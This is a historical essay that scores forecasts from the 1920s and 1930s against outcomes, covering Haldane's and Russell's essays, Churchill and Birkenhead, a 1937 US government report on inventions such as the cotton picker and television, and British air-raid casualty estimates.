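Wind now supplies roughly 30% of Britain's electricity, three centuries earlier than Haldane predicted, but hydrogen storage has hardly begun. Haldane expected the exhaustion of the coalfields to force the change. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 with plenty of coal still underground, because gas had become cheaper and governments wanted to cut carbon dioxide. He predicted two social consequences. The first was that smoke and ash would disappear, which has mostly happened, partly because of gas and nuclear power. The second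 was that industry would spread out because energy would be equally cheap everywhere, and there is little sign of that.

Haldane was bolder about food. He wrote that sugar and starch would be "about as cheap as sawdust" within a century, but sugar in 2023 cost several times as much as sawdust. He allowed 120 years, "but not much more", for factories to make a completely satisfactory diet from materials such as coal and atmospheric nitrogen. He expected farming then to become a luxury and everyone to live in cities. That deadline falls in about 2043, and nearly all food still starts on a farm. More than half of humanity now lives in towns and cities, and only about one British worker in a hundred farms, so a generous scorer might give him partial credit for the consequence. But farm machinery moved people off the land in Britain, and by Gilfillan's definition the change can't be an effect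 of food factories, because they don't exist.

The book became famous for its claim about ectogenesis, Haldane's word for growing a child outside the mother's body. He presented it in an essay that "a rather stupid undergraduate" would read to his supervisor 150 years later. In the essay, Haldane himself grows rat embryos in serum in 1925, and two scientists, Dupont and Schwarz, produce the first such child in 1951, after keeping a dead woman's ovary alive for five years. By 1968 France is producing 60,000 children a year this way, and by the student's own time fewer than 30% of British children are "born of woman".

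No one has gestated a child this way. Doctors did learn to fertilise human eggs outside the body, and the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978 after an ordinary pregnancy. Saunders reports in Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact* that researchers grew human embryos for 13 days in 2016, and others tested on sheep an artificial womb designed for premature babies in 2017. Most of a pregnancy lies between the latest stage embryos have reached in a dish and the earliest stage at which an artificial womb can take over.

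It seems fair to count Haldane's 1951 date for ectogenesis as a miss. He led up to it by describing real experiments on rabbit embryos, and he insisted that recent work already foreshadowed every advance he predicted. In his own voice, though, he said only that ectogenesis seemed "neither impossible nor improbable". *The Idea of Ectogenesis in Daedalus; or Science and The Future* (Pinteric, 2025) treats the book as a set of predictions for 2073, which would leave open whether he was wrong.

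Haldane expected ectogenesis, the growth of a fetus outside the body, to separate sex from reproduction. He also expected it to let society choose a small number of superior parents, with startling gains in music and honesty. Contraception and fertility treatment have done much to separate sex from reproduction without ectogenesis. The selective breeding he predicted, which depended on his views about heredity, has not happened.

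In his only sentence on nuclear energy, Haldane wrote that on "thermodynamical grounds", which he didn't explain, he did "not much believe in the commercial possibility of induced radio-activity". Britain opened a nuclear power station at Calder Hall in 1956, and reactors now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. His doubt was reasonable for the methods of 1923, when physicists had to fire particles at a great many atoms to split one, which used far more energy than it released. Fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938, works differently because each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others.

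| Haldane's claim | Device | Date | Social consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power with stored hydrogen, about 2323 | Windmills yes, hydrogen storage barely | Wind very early, hydrogen still open | Less smoke, partly for other reasons; industry has not spread out |
| Sugar as cheap as sawdust, by 2023 | No | Missed | None given separately |
| Complete synthetic diet, about 2043 | Not yet | Still open | Fewer farmers, for other reasons |
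| First child gestated outside the body, 1951 | Not yet | Missed | Sex separated from reproduction by other means; no selective breeding |
| Nuclear energy not commercial | Wrong | None given | None given |

Saunders says in *Popular Science* that most of Haldane's predictions have been fulfilled. Of these five, only the one about windmills clearly has been. Saunders considered a longer list, including genetic modification, and mainly asked whether something like what Haldane predicted now exists. Among his other successes, Haldane expected chemists to isolate and synthesise the substance whose failure brings on the menopause, and doctors were prescribing hormone treatment for the menopause by the 1940s.

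Being a biologist doesn't seem to have helped him much. His worst prediction was about reproduction, which was close to his own research, and his best was about electrical engineering. One essay proves very little, but this fits Wise's finding that specific expertise was unrelated to accuracy.

### Russell's reply

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) answered Haldane within months in *Icarus or The Future of Science*. He said that long experience of statesmen had made him fear that science would be used to "promote the power of dominant groups, rather than to make men ...". He mostly left predicting inventions to Haldane and asked who would use them.

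Russell assumed that human motives, above all rivalry, would stay the same, and asked what new machinery would let people do. In the old empires a provincial governor made his own decisions, because orders took too long to reach him. The telegraph and telephone let a central government give the orders itself, and railways let it send troops if anyone disobeyed. One newspaper with a huge circulation cost less to produce than many small ones, so fewer people decided what everyone read. Russell called the result a rise in the "intensity of organization", which he defined as the average proportion of a person's acts, across the community, that are determined by some group's orders or advice. Because most organisations were national, he expected their leaders to use this obedience against other nations.

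He also warned scientists against assuming that people like themselves would run whatever they invented. A reform, he wrote, "once achieved, is handed over to the average citizen". He argued that if the state gained the power to sterilise people, officials would decide whom to sterilise, and might in time treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility. Several governments soon took that power, though they used it mainly on people they called mentally unfit rather than on political opponents.

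Russell's forecast has aged better than most of *Daedalus*, and the twentieth-century dictators who ruled by radio, telephone and secret police seem to bear it out. But its accuracy has to be judged by the claims Russell committed himself to, and he dated only two of them.

The first prediction was that the next fifty years or so would "see a still further increase in the power of governments", and that governments would tend to be the kind that the owners of armaments and raw materials wanted. The part about government power holds up. British public spending rose from about a quarter of national income in 1924 to over 40% in 1974. Spending is an imperfect measure of power, since a government that pays pensions isn't necessarily more domineering, but conscription, rationing and economic planning are also evidence of the increase.

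The second half is much harder to score. Russell wrote that the forms of democracy might survive in western countries, because those with military and economic power could control education and the press and so secure "a subservient democracy". A dictatorship would therefore confirm his forecast, and so would a free election if the scorer judged the voters subservient. One way to test the claim is to ask whether an elected government would take a major raw material away from its owners. Britain's did so in 1947, when it nationalised the coal mines. By that test Russell was wrong about Britain, although he could have replied that the owners were compensated and the state became the new holder of power.

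Russell's other claim with a date was that birth control would make the populations of most white nations stationary within fifty years. In 1974 the populations of Britain and the two Germanys had almost stopped growing, but those of the United States, Canada, Australia and France had not. Russell was right about the direction but too early for most countries. He made this forecast in a chapter where he said he did not wish "to be supposed to be making prophecies". His claim about governments came in an earlier chapter, without that disclaimer.

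Russell also made some confident political statements that turned out to be wrong. He wrote that constitutional control over armaments was "rapidly becoming obsolete", but the British Parliament has kept that control for another century. He thought physiologists would find ways to control emotion, so that the state could make workers' children obedient by injection. He thought the best hope for civilisation was for one group, "say the United States", to dominate the world, leading to a world government. American power grew enormously, but no world government followed.

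Claims about control seem to hold up better than claims about devices, partly because they require less foresight. Russell didn't have to know which machines would exist, only that powerful people would get hold of them, as they had with roads, gunpowder and printing. His claim is a useful warning for anyone who expects an invention to benefit everybody, but it is a weak forecast because it leaves out which group will gain and how much, the points on which people in 1924 disagreed.

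One of Haldane's political forecasts was very good. He wrote that in the next world war "no one will be behind the front line". He also thought it might take another such war or two to convince most people of the need for a world state. Governments founded the United Nations at the end of the Second World War, but they kept their sovereignty.

### Two politicians and the scientists of 1931

Lord Birkenhead, in *The World in 2030*, admitted to an "inferior scientific equipment", and Winston Churchill had no scientific training either when he published *Fifty Years Hence* (1931). Both still did better than Haldane on nuclear energy. Birkenhead said flatly that somebody would learn to harness it before 2030, and Churchill wrote that vastly more important sources of power would "surely be discovered". Nuclear bombs followed Churchill's essay by 14 years and nuclear power stations by 25. However,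 those power stations split uranium, whereas Churchill had described combining hydrogen atoms into helium, a method no power station yet uses.

Churchill and Birkenhead were not working independently, although someone scoring forecasts in bulk would probably count these as two successes. Both wrote that 50,000 tons of water, the amount a large liner displaces, held enough energy to move Ireland into the Atlantic. Both described a 600-horsepower engine with fuel for a thousand hours in a tank the size of a fountain pen, and both said that scientists still lacked the match to light the bonfire. Churchill was a close friend of Birkenhead and may have borrowed from him. They may also have had the same informant, since the physicist Frederick Lindemann kept Churchill up to date on science, according to an editorial note to another of Churchill's articles. Birkenhead in turn took a good deal from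 Haldane, including nitrogen-fixing microbes, synthetic food and ectogenesis, and named him in the preface as a predecessor. Agreement among several essays of the period may therefore reflect only one opinion.

Churchill wrote that people could predict inventions "with some assurance" but could only guess at their effects on habits and outlook, a difference that Wise later measured. His own record fits this fairly well. He expected wireless telephones and television to let people join a conversation in a distant room as if they had put their heads in at the window, and video calls now do this. He concluded that gathering in cities would become superfluous, but The Roots of Progress notes in *Fusion, artificial wombs, and lab-grown meat* that this is far from coming true.

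Some of the inventions Churchill predicted also came late. He wrote that people would escape the absurdity of growing a whole chicken to eat the breast or wing. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Winston Churchill Imagined the Lab-Grown Hamburger*, cooks fried the first laboratory-grown hamburger in 2013, 32 years after his fifty-year forecast ended. He also thought it "may well be possible" within the fifty years to grow human workers under glass, with stunted minds and no ambition beyond tending a machine. He said Christian civilisation would prevent this, but it might suit Soviet Russia. Birkenhead had imagined the same kind of worker and asked what ruling class could resist creating them, but decided that production would become so cheap that nobody would need them.

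Electronic voting is Birkenhead's best example of a technology that became possible without having the social effect he described. He wrote that by 2030 party spokesmen would address every voter at home, equipment in the telephone exchanges would count the nation's votes, and the result would be out within twenty minutes. The electorate might then decide each vital question itself. Engineers could have built such a system decades ago, but no large country governs itself this way because the obstacles were never mainly technical.

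In September 1931 *The New York Times* marked its eightieth anniversary by asking eminent men, most of them scientists, to describe the world of 2011. *Views of 2011 From 1931*, a post on the law-firm blog Abnormal Use, quoted their answers and graded them informally. The physician W. J. Mayo said that medical progress suggested an average life of 70 years, up from 58; the American figure was about 78. The physicist Arthur Compton expected neighbouring nations to form voluntary unions of continental size under a central government. The blog compared this with the United Nations. The European Union is a closer match, although its central government is weak. Compton also expected China to become more prominent.

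The two most confident forecasts were the worst. The physicist Michael Pupin wrote that "one can safely prophesy" an industrial democracy that would guarantee workers a fair share of what they produced. Robert Millikan, also a physicist, thought it "almost certain" that the scientific method would spread to social problems, and admired President Hoover's grasp of this. Both men wanted what they predicted, which may explain their confidence.

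Ogburn, the only sociologist in the group, did best on social life. He correctly predicted more divorce, bigger government, fewer farmers, and lives for women that were more like men's and "spent more outside the home". Wells had completely missed this change in women's lives. Ogburn was also right that inequality would remain. Most of his correct predictions extended trends he could already see. He was wrong that poverty would disappear, and badly wrong about population, which he put at 160 million and "either stationary or declining". There were about 311 million Americans in 2011. Simply assuming that the country would keep adding as many people each decade as it did in the 1920s would have given a closer forecast of about 260 million. Ogburn expected the birth rate to keep falling, but it rose after the Second World War.

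### Were these books meant as predictions?

Saunders would object to much of this scoring. He calls the To-Day and To-Morrow books "speculative nonfiction" and values them mainly for exploring possibilities. In the University of Birmingham's *Behind the FUTURES series*, he says that a modern series he helped launch on the same model aims "not so much to prophesy as to generate new ideas". He also says that predictions have "an unstable afterlife". Haldane, for example, looked foolish about nuclear power after 1945, then seemed prescient again when biologists mapped the human genome. As exploration, *Daedalus* succeeded whether or not anyone ever builds an artificial womb, because it gave people an idea to argue about, and Aldous Huxley used that idea in *Brave New World*.

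Saunders himself stresses one very large failure in the series, which is that no contributor foresaw the electronic computer. Even judged as exploration, a set of 110 books that ranged so widely might have been expected to include it somewhere. H. Stafford Hatfield came close in 1928, when he wrote that engineers had built mechanical limbs and senses and now needed a "mechanical brain" to link them. But he thought in terms of mechanical control, and assumed that a problem with as many variables as air navigation would be too complicated for a machine. British codebreakers had a programmable electronic computer working by the end of 1943.

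The essayists also gave their readers good reason to treat the books as forecasts. Saunders says in Oxford University Press' *To-Day and To-Morrow* that they wanted prediction to become more scientific. Haldane attached 50, 120 and 400 years to particular claims, and called it "a fairly safe prophecy" that light would cost a fiftieth of its price in half a century. In 1925, a socialist reviewer in the World Socialist Movement's *What is the Future of Civilisation?* reported the windmills as Haldane's opinion of what England would look like in four hundred years. Saunders credits the series with some "impressively accurate" predictions, so its failed predictions should count against it.

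The hardest essays to score are the imaginary histories, in which a future narrator, such as Haldane's undergraduate, looks back on events that the author's readers have yet to live through. Saunders's *Imagined futures* describes how Vera Brittain used such a narrator in 1929 to report a Married Women's Independence Act of 1949 that let mothers continue their careers. Parliament passed no such act, but by 1946 Britain had stopped dismissing women teachers and most women civil servants when they married, so her forecast was very close for a dated prediction about society. She also thought television would reduce adultery by relieving boredom. An author can disown a fictional narrator's precise details if they turn out wrong, so a scorer should probably mark the events and treat the dates as rough.

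The physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), came nearest to giving a numerical probability. He imagined people living in huge artificial globes in space, with their brains in mechanical bodies and their thoughts linked by radio, and he gave this scheme "or something like it" about "an even chance of occurring". He set no date, so the forecast can never be proved wrong. He wrote that prediction was most reliable for the material world and that human desires were the hardest thing to foresee. He also warned that people had never learnt to reason separately about "the future of desire and the future of fate". In a foreword dated November 1968, Bernal (1970) judged that the closing chapters, where he had put the whole scheme together, most needed alteration and "real predictive power", and he did not claim to have been only exploring.

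## A United States government report of 1937, checked invention by invention

The essayists of the 1920s mostly worked alone and chose their own subjects. In the 1930s the United States government paid for a more methodical attempt at forecasting, by a subcommittee of the National Resources Committee, a New Deal planning agency. Ogburn directed the research, Gilfillan wrote about how to predict inventions and their effects, and specialists surveyed particular industries. Their report, *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), ran to 388 pages. Time's *Whither Technology?* gave its length as 450,000 words and reported that President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

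The report's subtitle included "the social implications of new inventions", but some scientists remember the project as an attempt to guess the next discoveries. The chemist John Meurig Thomas (2014), in *Foresight, Unpredictability & Chance in Chemistry & Cognate Subjects*, describes Roosevelt asking experts what developments to expect, and uses the episode to show how unpredictable science is.

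The committee extended visible trends, listed inventions that already existed at least in rough form, and reasoned from each invention to the people who would use it, the people it would replace and the institutions that would have to adjust. According to the syndicated newspaper article *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, Ogburn justified forecasting by arguing that if the government had foreseen the car and other inventions in 1900, it could have built wider highways, planned the big cities better and prevented much crime.

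He added that foresight would have eased the transfer of some functions from small local governments to a more capable central one, which the article's writer took as reflecting some of the administration's own philosophy. The committee, itself a planning agency, also recommended a permanent board to watch for new inventions and coordinate the planning boards already operating in 47 states and 1,100 cities. Congress abolished the committee's successor in 1943.

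### The fifty-year interval

The committee thought forecasting was possible mainly because inventions mature slowly. It averaged the time each stage took for 19 inventions that people had voted the most useful of those introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, the first practical use came 24 years after the first working model or patent. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use another 12, for a total of 50 years.

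On this schedule, an invention that first worked in 1920 would find a practical use in 1944, succeed commercially in 1958 and become important in 1970. If that is typical, nearly every invention that would matter by 1960 already existed in 1937 as a patent or a clumsy prototype. A forecaster could then carefully survey existing inventions instead of imagining new ones. The long interval would also give governments time to reduce cultural lag.

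All 19 inventions in the average had succeeded, so it gives some idea of when a successful invention will become important, but not of how many inventions patented in the same years failed. The voters also couldn't choose inventions that had yet to become important, so the slowest successes are missing and the true average may be longer than 50 years.

The interval also depends on which date counts as the start. According to *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*, in Invention & Technology, Angus Campbell of Chicago built his first cotton picker in 1889 and then spent 20 years taking improved versions to the South for testing. Farmers could not buy a commercially successful picker until 1948, 59 years after his first. But other inventors had patented cotton pickers since 1850, and the brothers John and Mack Rust, whose machine worried people in the 1930s, had started in the 1920s. The interval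 could be a century, six decades or about twenty years, depending on which of these dates is used. Gilfillan's other average, of 33 years, also suggests that the figure of 50 deserves little weight.

### Thirteen inventions

The committee named 13 inventions that planning boards should start studying at once. The predicted consequences in the table below come from *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*.

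| Invention | How far it spread | Predicted social consequence, and what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Picked 10% of American cotton by 1951 and 90% by about 1967 | Surplus Southern labour may flood Northern and Western cities. It did, but mostly for other reasons |
| Air conditioning | In most American homes by 1980 | May or may not affect Southern cities and bring factories to warm regions. Both grew |
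| Plastics | Almost universal | May replace wood. True of many household goods, not of house frames |
| Photoelectric cell | Common in doors, factories and cameras, later in solid-state form | More automatic factories, lighter work, unemployment. No lasting mass unemployment followed |
| Cotton-like and wool-like fibres from cellulose | Rayon spread, but nylon and polyester later overtook it | "Full effects" still to come, not specified |
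| Synthetic rubber | Standard since the Second World War | None given |
| Prefabricated houses | A small share of new houses | None given |
| Television | In nearly nine American homes in ten by 1960 | Theatres in millions of homes, stronger propaganda, changed schools. The first came true |
| Facsimile | Common in offices by the late 1980s, never as a home newspaper | Newspapers and messages recorded at home and at work. True only of messages at work |
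| Car trailer | Common for holidays; a minority live in mobile homes | May change how vast numbers live and work. True of a minority |
| Petrol from coal | Wartime Germany and later South Africa, hardly at all in the United States | Would change which resources to plan for. It did not in the United States |
| Steep-flight aircraft (such as autogiros and helicopters) | Helicopters do specialised work | None given |
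| Tray agriculture (hydroponics) | Some greenhouse vegetables, a tiny share of food | None given |

Six of the 13 inventions (46%) clearly spread: the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, synthetic rubber and television. The score rises to 77% if we add the four that spread in a narrower form than people hoped: cellulose fibres, facsimile, trailers and steep-flight aircraft. Counting near misses raised Hines's score for Kahn and Wiener by a similar amount, though 13 items are too few for the resemblance to mean much. Calling the rest failures would be harsh, because the committee recommended these inventions for study without promising that they would all succeed. Studying tray agriculture for a year or two would have cost very little.

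Even the successes could depend on events that an engineer could not have predicted from the invention itself. Synthetic rubber became a major American industry because Japan captured most of the world's rubber plantations in 1942. Rayon was more successful than people shopping for clothes might have noticed, because it quickly replaced cotton in tyre cord and fabric, which had been cotton's largest single use before the war.

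The article correctly predicted how the photoelectric cell, or "electric eye", would be used, but not its consequence. It describes a cell that picks out defective tin cans as they pass on a belt, which is close to how factories inspect goods now. It calls the resulting unemployment "obvious". Inspectors did lose work to such devices, but American unemployment stayed below 7% in every year from 1946 to 1971 while automatic equipment spread. Ogburn's subcommittee was more careful about total employment, remarking that inventions "create jobs as well as take them away" (quoted in Old Magazine Articles, an archive of period journalism).

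### The cotton picker and the people who left the land

Ogburn's most alarming forecast was about the mechanical cotton picker. He asked whether the South's surplus workers would flood the cities of the North and West, and warned that the effect on Black Americans "may be catastrophic". He also expected the picker to affect farm tenancy and thought it might greatly change the South's political system.

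Many people shared the fear. The Rusts demonstrated their machine in 1936, and about a week later Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, spoke about it at Tuskegee, Alabama. According to Time, he cited an estimate that an efficient picker might displace over half a million tenant families. Most of the people at risk were white. The Social Welfare History Project's *Southern Farm Tenancy* (1936) lists about five and a half million white and slightly over three million Black people in cotton tenancy. But Black farmers were more exposed, since four in five were tenants, compared with about half of white farmers.

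The mechanical cotton picker arrived later than people feared and then spread quickly. International Harvester began commercial production in 1948. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) shows that machines harvested 10% of American cotton by 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later. California passed the 10% mark in 1949 and Mississippi in 1953, but Alabama and South Carolina did not reach it until 1961.

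By then many tenants had already gone. Fligstein (1983), in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, reports that the South lost about 416,000 white tenant farmers and 313,000 Black ones between 1930 and 1950. The total of 729,000 is far more than the half million in Wallace's warning, yet machines had hardly begun to pick the crop in those years. In 1944 the economist Gunnar Myrdal still wrote in *An American Dilemma* that someone might eventually perfect the mechanical picker.

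Fligstein attributes the losses of the 1930s to federal farm policy. From 1933 the government paid cotton growers to plant less, to raise the price. According to the Chicago Defender's *With the Magazines* (1935), the programme cut acreage to 40% below earlier levels in 1934 and 25% below them in 1935, and plantation owners evicted tenants wholesale. The rules required landlords to share the payment with their tenants and keep them on, but a tenant who complained had to take his case to a committee of the county agent and prominent locals, who were usually other planters. In 1935 some officials tried to enforce a rule against displacing tenants. Their chief demanded their dismissal, and Wallace agreed. At Tuskegee a year later, Wallace worried about what a machine might do to tenants.

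To test this explanation, Fligstein compared 741 cotton-growing counties. Those that received larger farm payments in 1934 lost more people over the decade. Each additional $100,000 was associated with a net loss of about seven more Black residents per hundred, after allowing for changes in cotton acreage, tractors and tenancy. Tractors had no significant separate effect on Black migration, though they did displace some Black tenants, and mechanical cotton pickers were not yet on sale. The result is striking but not quite conclusive, because counties that grew more cotton received larger payments. The payments may therefore partly measure how heavily a county depended on a crop whose price had fallen to six cents a pound. Fligstein also did not test the extent to which higher wages elsewhere drew people away.

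The displacement was easy to see in June 1937, the month the committee finished its report. At five one morning that month, the photographer Dorothea Lange was in Memphis as a thousand cotton hoers climbed onto trucks for a day's work in Arkansas. In her caption, held by the Oakland Museum of California, she explained that tenants "swept from the land" had taken refuge in the towns and that planters now hired them only by the season.

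In the 1940s war industries offered better jobs, and about 1.6 million more Black people left the South than moved there, nearly all of them before the picker could have replaced them. The picker could therefore have caused the predicted migration mainly in the 1950s, and economists disagree about how much it did. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21% to machines. Donald Holley later put the shares at 60% and 40%. If wages were the main cause, workers left first, and farmers bought machines because they were short of workers.

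Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, reached the opposite conclusion with better data from 12 states. Their strongest evidence is that pay for picking fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964, whereas a shortage of pickers should have raised it. In three of their four calculations, cheaper machine harvesting explained between 47% and 65% of the yearly decline in hand picking. The Soil Bank, a programme that paid farmers to take land out of cotton, also had a large effect in the four years it operated. In the fourth calculation, machines explained only 10% of the decline and wages in other jobs explained 26%. That calculation left crop yields out of the equation for farmers' demand for labour, which Grove and Heinicke thought questionable, but the difference shows how much the estimates depend on the model.

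Some workers who lost picking jobs stayed nearby or moved to small towns rather than to cities like Chicago. Grove and Heinicke cite Heinicke's earlier estimate that the mechanical picker alone accounted for at most a quarter of the migration in the 1950s.

How well Ogburn did therefore depends on whether he is judged on the changes he predicted or on the cause he gave for them. Millions of people moved from the rural South to Northern and Western cities, the tenant system disappeared, and Southern politics changed. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that planters had opposed federal welfare programmes in order to keep their workers dependent on them, and dropped their opposition once machines did the picking. As a description of what happened, Ogburn's forecast is one of the best of the period. But most of this migration would have happened without the picker, so by Gilfillan's definition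 it was not the picker's effect. The mistake mattered for planning, because an official who waited for the machine would have missed the evictions that his own government was paying for.

The government subsidised the mechanisation of cotton, and proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them relocate failed. The warning therefore did not prompt the government to prevent the predicted outcome.

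### Air conditioning and Southern cities

The committee wrote that cooling buildings in hot weather "may or may not within the next generation" affect Southern cities and encourage factories in warmer regions, a forecast that no outcome could contradict. If the phrase expresses a probability, it is about 50%, and under the squared penalty described earlier, a 50% forecast loses 0.25 whatever happens. The committee deserves some credit for raising the right question, since few people in 1937 connected machines for cooling cinemas with where people would live.

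Its implied answer looks right today. The South's share of the American population has risen from 31.5% in 1940 to about 38% now, and cities such as Houston and Phoenix have grown enormously. The timing looks less accurate, because the next generation would have been adults by the mid-1960s and the South's share was still only 31% in 1970. The later rise fits the spread of home air conditioning fairly well, since fewer than one in five Southern homes had it in 1960 and nearly three-quarters had it by 1980.

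It is hard to attribute most of Houston's growth to air conditioning. The city's population more than doubled in the 1920s, when almost nobody had air conditioning, and grew by about 55% in each of the 1940s and 1950s, when most homes still lacked it. Growth slowed to around 30% a decade in the 1960s and 1970s, as air-conditioned homes became common. Houston also annexed a good deal of land, which inflates some of these figures. A forecaster in 1937 who ignored air conditioning and assumed that Houston would keep growing fast would have been right.

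The other difficulty is that many things changed in the South at about the same time. The government built military bases there and placed defence contracts, highways made it cheaper to ship goods north, and employers liked the low wages and weak unions. More Americans also retired on pensions and could live where they chose. Air conditioning probably made all of this easier, particularly in offices and factories, which had it before most homes did. It is hard to believe that so many people would have moved to Phoenix without it. But the forecast was about growth caused by air conditioning, and we can't separate that from other growth using population figures alone. The South's flat share up to 1970 is also hard to interpret, because the people leaving the cotton fields offset many of those arriving in the cities.

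### Television and the newspaper by radio

Television and facsimile were at a similar stage in 1937. Both could send pictures by radio to a special receiver in the home. Within 25 years, nearly every American family had a television, but almost none had a facsimile machine for printing newspapers.

The committee thought that television might place "theaters into millions of homes", and it did. Americans went to the cinema about half as often in 1960 as in 1946. The committee also feared that television would increase the "already astounding possibilities of propaganda". Whether it did depends on what counts as propaganda, because most of the persuasion on American television was advertising for products such as soap and cars and, from 1952, for presidential candidates. Television's effect on schools, which the committee thought might be radical, was small.

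The committee imagined a facsimile machine that would record messages, bulletins and even whole newspapers at home or in the office. This was a common idea. Wang, in *Technological predictions*, found a 1938 forecast of a newspaper arriving by radio every morning, which said that "only perfection of certain technical details" stood in the way. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* started sending such a paper to a handful of receivers that December. The service never became popular in St. Louis or elsewhere.

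Ogburn had second thoughts in a 1947 essay, quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*. He observed that a newspaper from an ordinary press was a cheap substitute. Farmers, whose papers came late, might want the machine, but only those with electricity could use it, and they would probably rather spend the money on another invention. They could also hear the news more cheaply on the radio.

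This is a good analysis, and Ogburn could have written all of it in 1937, because printed newspapers, radio news and farms without electricity already existed. The technical experts worried about the quality of the facsimile machine, but the main obstacle was that its customers already had something nearly as good. Television had no such rival, since the only other way to see moving pictures was to go out and pay for a ticket each time. If the committee had asked what people would use instead of each invention, it might have put facsimile and television in different groups.

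In *Invention and the Patent System* (1964), a study for a congressional committee, Gilfillan still listed the home newspaper printed by radio, along with the prefabricated house, among the basic inventions that society lacked. He blamed a lack of support for development, because such inventions took so long to mature that a 17-year patent expired before it could reward the inventor. That is a fair explanation for television's slow start, but it is less convincing for the radio newspaper, which newspapers and broadcasters had paid to develop and the public had been able to try. Facsimile machines did become common in the 1980s in offices, where a signed contract or a drawing had to arrive the same day and the post was too slow.

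### Nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jets and computers

Critics usually say that the 1937 report missed the five most important technologies of the next decade. None of the five is on its list of 13 inventions, but a 388-page report can discuss an invention without listing it, and for computers the criticism is too strong. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions* reports that the electron tube, which some considered the greatest invention of the century, could be used "to perform mathematical calculations". Eight years later American engineers finished ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 tubes. The committee was far from predicting the computer, but it identified the right component and the right use for it. The article doesn't mention the other four technologies, though the full report might.

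Of the five, nuclear energy is the best example of an invention that nobody could have predicted in 1937. The astronomer Martin Rees argues in his lecture *Science in a Complex World* that the biggest innovations are the least predictable because they are new in kind and don't extend anything that came before. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch's report on fission appeared in *Nature* in February 1939, according to the National Academies' history, and no committee could have described a uranium reactor two years earlier. Even Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atomic nucleus, had said that people who expected power from it were "talking moonshine", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Future imperfect*. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, in a passage reproduced by Fabius Maximus (2017), points out that the first chain reaction started in Chicago only five years after Rutherford's death.

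Even so, the committee could have considered the possibility, as Churchill and Birkenhead had. It could sensibly have written that the energy existed, that the leading expert doubted anyone could use it, and that the consequences would be very large if he was wrong.

The other four did not depend on discoveries yet to be made. Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in 1930 and ran one in England in April 1937, two months before the date on the report. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929. Nobody had yet purified it, so predicting penicillin itself would have been rash. But doctors were already curing infections with the new sulphonamide drugs, and forecasting more and better drugs against bacteria needed no special insight. Alan Turing had published the idea of a general-purpose computing machine, though in a paper on mathematical logic that few planners would have read.

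The report missed radar. The US Navy had detected aircraft with radio pulses in 1936, while the report was being written, but kept the work secret. The idea was already public, however. Time credits Hugo Gernsback with predicting radar in his early science fiction.

The committee's basic assumption, that the important inventions of the near future already existed in some form, was right for four of the five. Its fifty-year timetable was much too slow. Counted from Fleming's discovery and Whittle's patent, it would have made antibiotics and jets important only in about 1980. American factories were mass-producing penicillin by 1944, jet fighters entered combat that same year, and the atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Development was this fast because governments at war paid for it.

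## British estimates of air-raid casualties, set against the raids that came

Ogburn's committee seldom put numbers on the social consequences it predicted, but in the same year, 1937, Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence did. The committee, in which ministers and service chiefs planned for war, was considering how to compensate civilians for air-raid injuries. It assumed that an enemy might bomb Britain for sixty days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1,200,000. The German air force began its main attack on London three years later. British officials estimated the weight of the bombs and counted the dead and injured, so this forecast can be checked in more detail than almost any other from the period.

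The social researcher Richard Titmuss made the best-known comparison in *Problems of Social Policy*, an official history of the wartime social services. He went through thousands of government papers to write it.

### Where fifty casualties per ton came from

According to Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles during the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton, including 1,413 deaths. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) gives the same number of deaths, taken from official statistics of 1919. In crowded London, two daylight raids caused 121 casualties per ton and sixteen night raids caused 52. In 1924 the Air Staff decided it was "fair to assume" fifty casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them fatal.

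Using London's rate to predict casualties in London was reasonable, but the night figure came from only about 21 tons of bombs. Titmuss lists its faults in a note to his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. Two of the sixteen raids accounted for over 40% of the 1,088 casualties. One incident, at a printing works in Long Acre, killed 38 people and injured 85. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for an air-raid shelter caused another 28. The official history of the air war also put the tonnage higher, at about 24½. If we leave out those 158 people and use the higher tonnage, the rate falls to 38 per ton. That is still about twice the rate Titmuss found for 1940–41, so these two corrections would have removed only part of the error.

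Applying the same rate every day was also a mistake. Under heavy bombing people die, go to hospital or leave, so there are fewer people for each later bomb to hit. The effect would have been large over sixty days, since 1.8 million casualties would have been a fifth of the nine million people in and around London.

While the rate stayed at fifty, the expected weight of attack kept rising. The heaviest raid on London in 1918 had delivered three tons.

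| Date of estimate | Expected weight of bombs |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day, indefinitely |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | At most 150 tons a day |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, and perhaps 3,500 on the first day |
| March 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

The Air Staff based its 1937 estimate on less than Germany's full bombing capacity. It expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, which could carry 2,250 tons of bombs a day. It subtracted a third because that share of the bombers would be attacking France. Further deductions for British fighters and guns, bad weather and forced landings reduced the figure to 644 tons a day.

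The Committee of Imperial Defence's total follows from multiplying these figures together. Fifty casualties per ton, at 600 tons a day for 60 days, makes 1,800,000, and a third of that is 600,000 dead. (Titmuss does not record the daily tonnage the committee used, but 600 fits exactly and is close to 644.)

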